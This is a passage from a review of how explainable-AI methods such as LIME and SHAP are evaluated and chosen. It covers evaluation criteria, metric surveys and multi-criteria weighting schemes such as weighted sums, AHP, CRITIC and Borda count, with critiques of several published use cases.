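The main human evidence on feature generation is still the finance professor's ratings of EFC's features, and that test didn't involve predicting a black box's output. A simple, direct test could use the insurer whose black box charges more for drivers under 25. One group would see LIME's explanation for a 23-year-old, which gives the range "32 or younger", and another would see localModel's, which gives "under 25". Both groups would then predict the price for a 28-year-old. If generated features help, the second group should predict the lower price more often.

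Such a test needs more participants than most of these studies had. Suppose better features raise the share of correct predictions from 70% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, a study would need about 1,250 independent answers per group. Several answers from the same person are not independent, so 50 answers from each of 25 people would not be enough.

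## Reviews of evaluation practice and ways of weighing the criteria

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and most papers that introduce an explanation method do not include one. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected 606 papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, about one in five tested it with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples in which the explanation looks sensible.

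An explanation that looks sensible may still be wrong about the model. Nauta and colleagues mention image-classifier explanations that closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the classifier. Someone who saw a bird's outline highlighted could easily conclude that the classifier had recognised its shape. A strange explanation, in turn, doesn't show whether the fault lies in the model or the explanation method. In the newsgroup example, LIME picked out the word "Posting" because of a fault in the classifier, but a faulty explanation method could have produced the same output.

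Evaluation seems to be even rarer among people who apply existing methods. In a scoping review, Mainali and Weber found that 81% of works that described a machine-learning application as explainable did not measure the quality of the explanations. Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) cite this figure in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, where they test LIME and SHAP on predictions of flight delays. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites another review, in which only 5% of 381 papers focused explicitly on in-depth evaluation of explanation methods.

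The reviews counted different kinds of paper and set different standards, so these percentages don't show that evaluation is getting worse. They also don't show that most explanations are wrong. Many applied researchers presumably rely on published tests of LIME or SHAP, but those are a poor substitute for running their own tests, because the fidelity of a LIME explanation depends on the black box, the case being explained and the settings.

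### Twelve properties and seven criteria

Nauta and colleagues argue that explanation quality has several dimensions, and they list twelve properties to evaluate. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reduced this and several other lists to seven criteria:

- parsimony: the explanation is short
- plausibility: it agrees with what people expect
- coverage: the method gives an explanation for every case
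- fidelity: the explanation reflects how the model really works
- continuity: similar cases get similar explanations
- consistency: the same case gets the same explanation every time
- efficiency: the method is fast and widely applicable

The two lists correspond as follows:

| Property in Nauta and colleagues | Meaning | Criterion in Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true of the model | Fidelity |
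| Completeness | It captures all of the model's reasoning | Fidelity |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Consistency |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Continuity |
| Contrastivity | The explanation is specific to this prediction | Plausibility |
| Covariate complexity | The features in it are simple | Parsimony |
| Compactness | It is short | Parsimony |
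| Composition | Its format suits the content | Left out |
| Confidence | It includes a measure of certainty | Left out |
| Context | It is relevant to the particular user | Left out, partly plausibility |
| Coherence | It agrees with prior knowledge | Plausibility |
| Controllability | The user can interact with it | Left out |

The twelve properties in the older list include no equivalent of coverage or efficiency, so a team using only that list would not compare running times. The newer list leaves out certainty, which Dembinsky and colleagues regard as additional information rather than a quality of the explanation. However, the experts surveyed by Liao and colleagues rated a statement of the explanation's limits among the most important criteria for auditing a model.

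Dembinsky and colleagues also exclude stability across retrained models, which appears in some earlier lists as consistency. They argue that two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. A scientist who wants to learn about the data might still care whether retraining changes the explanation.

### What the 41 groups of metrics cover

To find out how researchers measure the seven criteria, Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and kept 362 that proposed a metric requiring no human participants. They sorted the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly, and three more do so in part. Twelve groups measure plausibility, two measure coverage, two measure consistency, and one, execution time, measures efficiency.

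The counts reflect how many metrics researchers have invented, not how often they use them, because Dembinsky and colleagues excluded papers that only applied an existing metric. A criterion may also have few metrics because it is easy to measure. Running time is easy to measure, for example, while researchers still disagree about how to measure fidelity.

The largest group, with 119 papers, compares explanations with a known answer. In some of these papers, the known answer is what people marked as important in a picture or text. The model may have used something else, so agreement with human markings is better evidence of plausibility than of fidelity.

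Surrogate models raise a further problem because the fitting procedure already maximises fidelity, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a metric may stop being a reliable check once a method optimises for it. Scoring the surrogate on new inputs only partly solves this, because the score can't show whether the neighbourhood suits the user's question. Dembinsky and colleagues also recommend comparing a surrogate with a glass-box model trained directly on the data, as Craven and Shavlik did when they compared TREPAN with ordinary decision trees. If the glass-box model predicts as well as the black box, the team may not need the black box.

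### Where the other criteria fit

Several criteria for choosing a surrogate method fit easily into the list of seven, but others are properties of the method that no score for a finished explanation can capture:

| Criterion | Place among the seven | Metric found |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Fidelity | Many |
| Stability across reruns | Consistency | Yes |
| Stability under small changes in the input | Continuity | Yes |
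| Speed | Efficiency | Execution time |
| Model-agnosticism | Efficiency, under the name "portability" | None |
| Domain independence | Not named, at most part of efficiency | None |
| Automatic feature generation | None | None |
| Usefulness to people | None, with parsimony and plausibility as proxies | Needs participants |

Dembinsky and colleagues found no metric for portability and treat it as a descriptive property of a method. This makes sense, because a team needs to know whether a method works with the team's level of access to the model, and it could not learn that from a portability score of 0.8.

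Giving feature generation its own score would count its benefit twice, because that benefit already appears in the scores for other criteria. In the car insurance example, LIME's range "32 or younger" and localModel's "under 25" are equally short, so they score the same on parsimony, but localModel's range scores higher on fidelity because only it matches the black box's rule.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest a rough order of importance: fidelity, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, and finally coverage and efficiency, which they call a bonus. They add that the order depends on the application. A team should probably check access requirements and running time first, though, because it can't use a method that needs access it doesn't have, or that takes 58 days to explain 1,000 predictions, however faithful the explanations are.

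### From criteria to a choice

In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) examined fifteen earlier surveys and observed that existing criteria focus on judging one method at a time, which leaves it unclear how to compare two methods.

The simplest comparison starts with hard requirements. If the black box returns only labels and the team must explain each decision within five seconds, it can exclude every method that fails either condition. Next, it can drop any method that another one matches or beats on every criterion. Only the remaining methods involve a real trade-off, and a common way to settle it is a weighted sum,

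$$S=\sum_j w_j s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the method's score on criterion $j$ and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1.

Suppose two methods remain, with these invented scores:

| Method | Fidelity | Stability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With weights of 0.6 for fidelity and 0.2 each for stability and speed, A wins:

$$S_A=0.42+0.19+0.20=0.81,\qquad S_B=0.51+0.12+0.10=0.73.$$

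With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, B wins by 0.82 to 0.73. If stability and speed share the remaining weight equally, B leads when the weight on fidelity exceeds about 0.74. Further measurement of the two methods could not determine whether that weight should be 0.6 or 0.9, because the choice depends on what the explanations are for.

The scale used to score each criterion can change which method ranks first, just as the weights can. Suppose A takes one second per explanation and B takes two, and the team calculates speed as the fastest time divided by the method's own time, which gives the scores of 1.00 and 0.50. A bank clerk would hardly notice the extra second, so the team might instead give full marks to any method that takes less than five seconds. With the first set of weights, B's total then rises from 0.73 to 0.83, which puts B ahead of A.

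A weighted sum also lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. Under the first weights, A's advantage in speed counts for 0.10 and its disadvantage in fidelity for only 0.09. An auditor would probably reject that trade-off. Requiring a fidelity of at least 0.80 would prevent it by excluding A before the scores are added.

### A framework with ten ranking formulas

*A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) presents software that implements this procedure. It covers 113 methods, the ones with available code from an initial list of 249. The user first filters these by properties such as data type, whether the explanation covers one prediction or the whole model, and whether the method is model-agnostic. The user then supplies test results for the remaining methods and chooses one of three ways to set the weights.

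The first way to weigh the criteria is to rate each one from 1 to 10. The second is the analytic hierarchy process, in which the user compares criteria in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The software calculates weights from the answers and can detect contradictions, such as ranking fidelity above stability, stability above speed, and speed above fidelity. Comparing pairs becomes tiring with many criteria, so the researchers recommend three to seven, and no more than nine.

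The third way, CRITIC, derives the weights from the test results. In its usual form,

$$w_j=\frac{c_j}{\sum_k c_k},\qquad c_j=\sigma_j\sum_k(1-r_{jk}),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the methods' scores on criterion $j$ and $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between criteria $j$ and $k$. A criterion gets a large weight if the methods differ on it and the other criteria don't already show the same difference.

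The researchers call these weights objective, which means only that nobody had to state a preference. CRITIC usually rescales each criterion first, so that the worst method scores 0 and the best scores 1. For A and B, this gives fidelity a weight of 0.5 and the other two criteria 0.25 each, because fidelity favours B while stability and speed both favour A. On the rescaled scores, the two methods tie at 0.5, and they would still tie if their fidelity differed by 0.001 instead of 0.15.

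Once it has the weights, the software ranks the methods with ten formulas and combines the rankings by Borda count. With three methods, each ranking gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last, so a method can score at most 20 points.

### Three use cases

The first use case was a neural network that detects hateful images. Seventy people aged 18 to 22 rated explanations from LIME, SHAP and GradCAM on five criteria. Pairwise comparisons gave almost half the weight (0.476) to trustworthiness. All ten formulas produced the same ranking, with 20 points for LIME, 10 for SHAP and 0 for GradCAM.

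This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all ten formulas used the same ratings. The ratings for every criterion were opinions, and any explanation that increased people's confidence in the model scored higher on the question about trust, as in the Bosch study. The researchers also asked for model-agnostic methods, but their filter let through GradCAM, which they themselves describe as model-specific.

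In the second use case, an imagined doctor chooses a method to explain a random forest that predicts diabetes. The researchers took test results from an earlier benchmark and used CRITIC to set the weights. Tree SHAP ranked first with 19 points, ahead of Kernel SHAP with 6 and LIME with 5. This choice is reasonable as long as the hospital keeps the random forest. If it might switch to a neural network, it should make model-agnosticism a hard requirement, which would exclude Tree SHAP before the ranking.

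The third use case shows how much the weights can matter. It compared four methods for explaining a neural network's credit decisions, using 23 criteria and CRITIC weights. SHAP scored highest, with 29 of 30 possible points, and LIME scored 20. The researchers then varied the weights in 20 ways and applied all ten formulas each time. LIME ranked first in 81.5% of the 200 resulting rankings and SHAP in only 15%, so they concluded that LIME was more robust and reliable.

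The way they varied the weights undermines that conclusion. In each variation, they added the same number, between −0.40 and 0.40, to all 23 weights and rescaled the results to sum to 1. The original weights ranged from about 0.03 to 0.10. Adding 0.40 makes them nearly equal after rescaling, between 0.042 and 0.050. Subtracting 0.40 makes them all negative, and rescaling then gives the criteria with the largest original weights the smallest new ones. This reversal occurs in 8 of the 20 variations, and in one of them the largest original weight falls to 0.0002.

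With the two smallest changes, 0.021 up or down, SHAP came first in 18 of the 20 rankings. LIME's success therefore mainly shows that it does well when all 23 criteria count about equally. A more useful test would vary the weights within the range the bank's staff consider reasonable. When the weights were also varied in the first two use cases, LIME stayed first in 98.5% of the rankings and Tree SHAP in 94.3%.

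### The case for a single score

In *Towards a Unified Multidimensional Explainability Metric*, Makridis, Fatouros and colleagues (2026) combine fidelity, simplicity and stability into a score intended to apply beyond one decision, and demonstrate it on three open datasets. They store the scores for methods such as LIME and SHAP in a database, along with descriptions of the datasets and models, so that others can estimate a score for a new combination without running the tests.

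Such an estimate could help a team draw up a shortlist, but Makridis and colleagues note that the three properties may vary considerably with the dataset, the model and the user's expertise. A team that has already chosen its black box can measure fidelity and stability directly, and usually should, since this takes only queries and computing time.

The best argument for a single score is that people have to choose a method anyway. Few managers can weigh 23 measurements in their heads, and many of the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed chose between conflicting explanations by intuition or ease of implementation. Written weights let others repeat the calculation, object to a particular weight and see whether changing it would alter the decision.

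Weights can also come from an outside authority. Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rate each method from 1 to 5 on a set of properties and weight each property by whether the EU's AI Act makes it mandatory, partly relevant or optional. This gives each method a score between 0 and 1 for a particular article of the Act. They state that the score indicates potential for legal compliance, not general usefulness. A company that disagreed with the weights could check them against the law, but the ratings would still be a matter of judgement. The first ratings came from ChatGPT, and Sovrano and colleagues changed every one.

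### What a single score hides

If a report gives only the total score, readers cannot see the value judgements behind it. A customer who reads that method A scored 0.81 cannot tell that its fidelity was only 0.70, or that its speed raised the total. The total also looks like a measurement, even though the choice of weights and scales can determine which method ranks first.

A combined score also keeps the faults of the metrics in it. The trust score in the malnutrition study was higher for explanations whose top features hardly affected the prediction, and averaging that result with a robustness score did not correct it. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, observe that many researchers introduced metrics as by-products of new explanation methods, to show the advantages of those methods. A score built from such metrics may favour the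 methods they were introduced with.

A team that gives fidelity most of the weight still has to choose a fidelity metric. In *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that interpret documents, one fidelity metric's rankings correlated at about 0.5 to 0.65 with those of several others, while two metrics' rankings didn't correlate with any of the rest. If a second metric swapped the fidelity scores of A and B, A would win under both sets of weights. Dembinsky and colleagues found several proposals for combining metrics but no consensus.

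These objections are strongest when a team publishes only the total score. If it also publishes the individual scores, the weights it used, and the weights at which a different method would rank first, readers have most of what they need to dispute the ranking.

### Choosing for each case or combining methods

A team can choose a different explanation method for each prediction. *ProfileXAI* (2025) describes a system that selects SHAP, LIME or Anchors for each case based on measured criteria, then uses a language model to word the explanation for different kinds of user. In tests on heart disease and thyroid cancer data, no method was best on every measure. Selecting by case could raise average fidelity, but two patients with similar predictions might receive different kinds of explanation that are hard to compare.

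Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, instead combine the feature rankings of several methods, giving more weight to methods that score well on complexity, faithfulness and stability. This can reduce noise when the methods estimate the same quantity, but if they estimate different quantities, the combined ranking may not reflect any of them. In the earlier example of $f=3x_1+x_2$ at $(2,10)$, slopes rank $x_1$ first and setting features to zero ranks $x_2$ first. Combining the two rankings with equal weight gives a tie, although the features differ on both measures.
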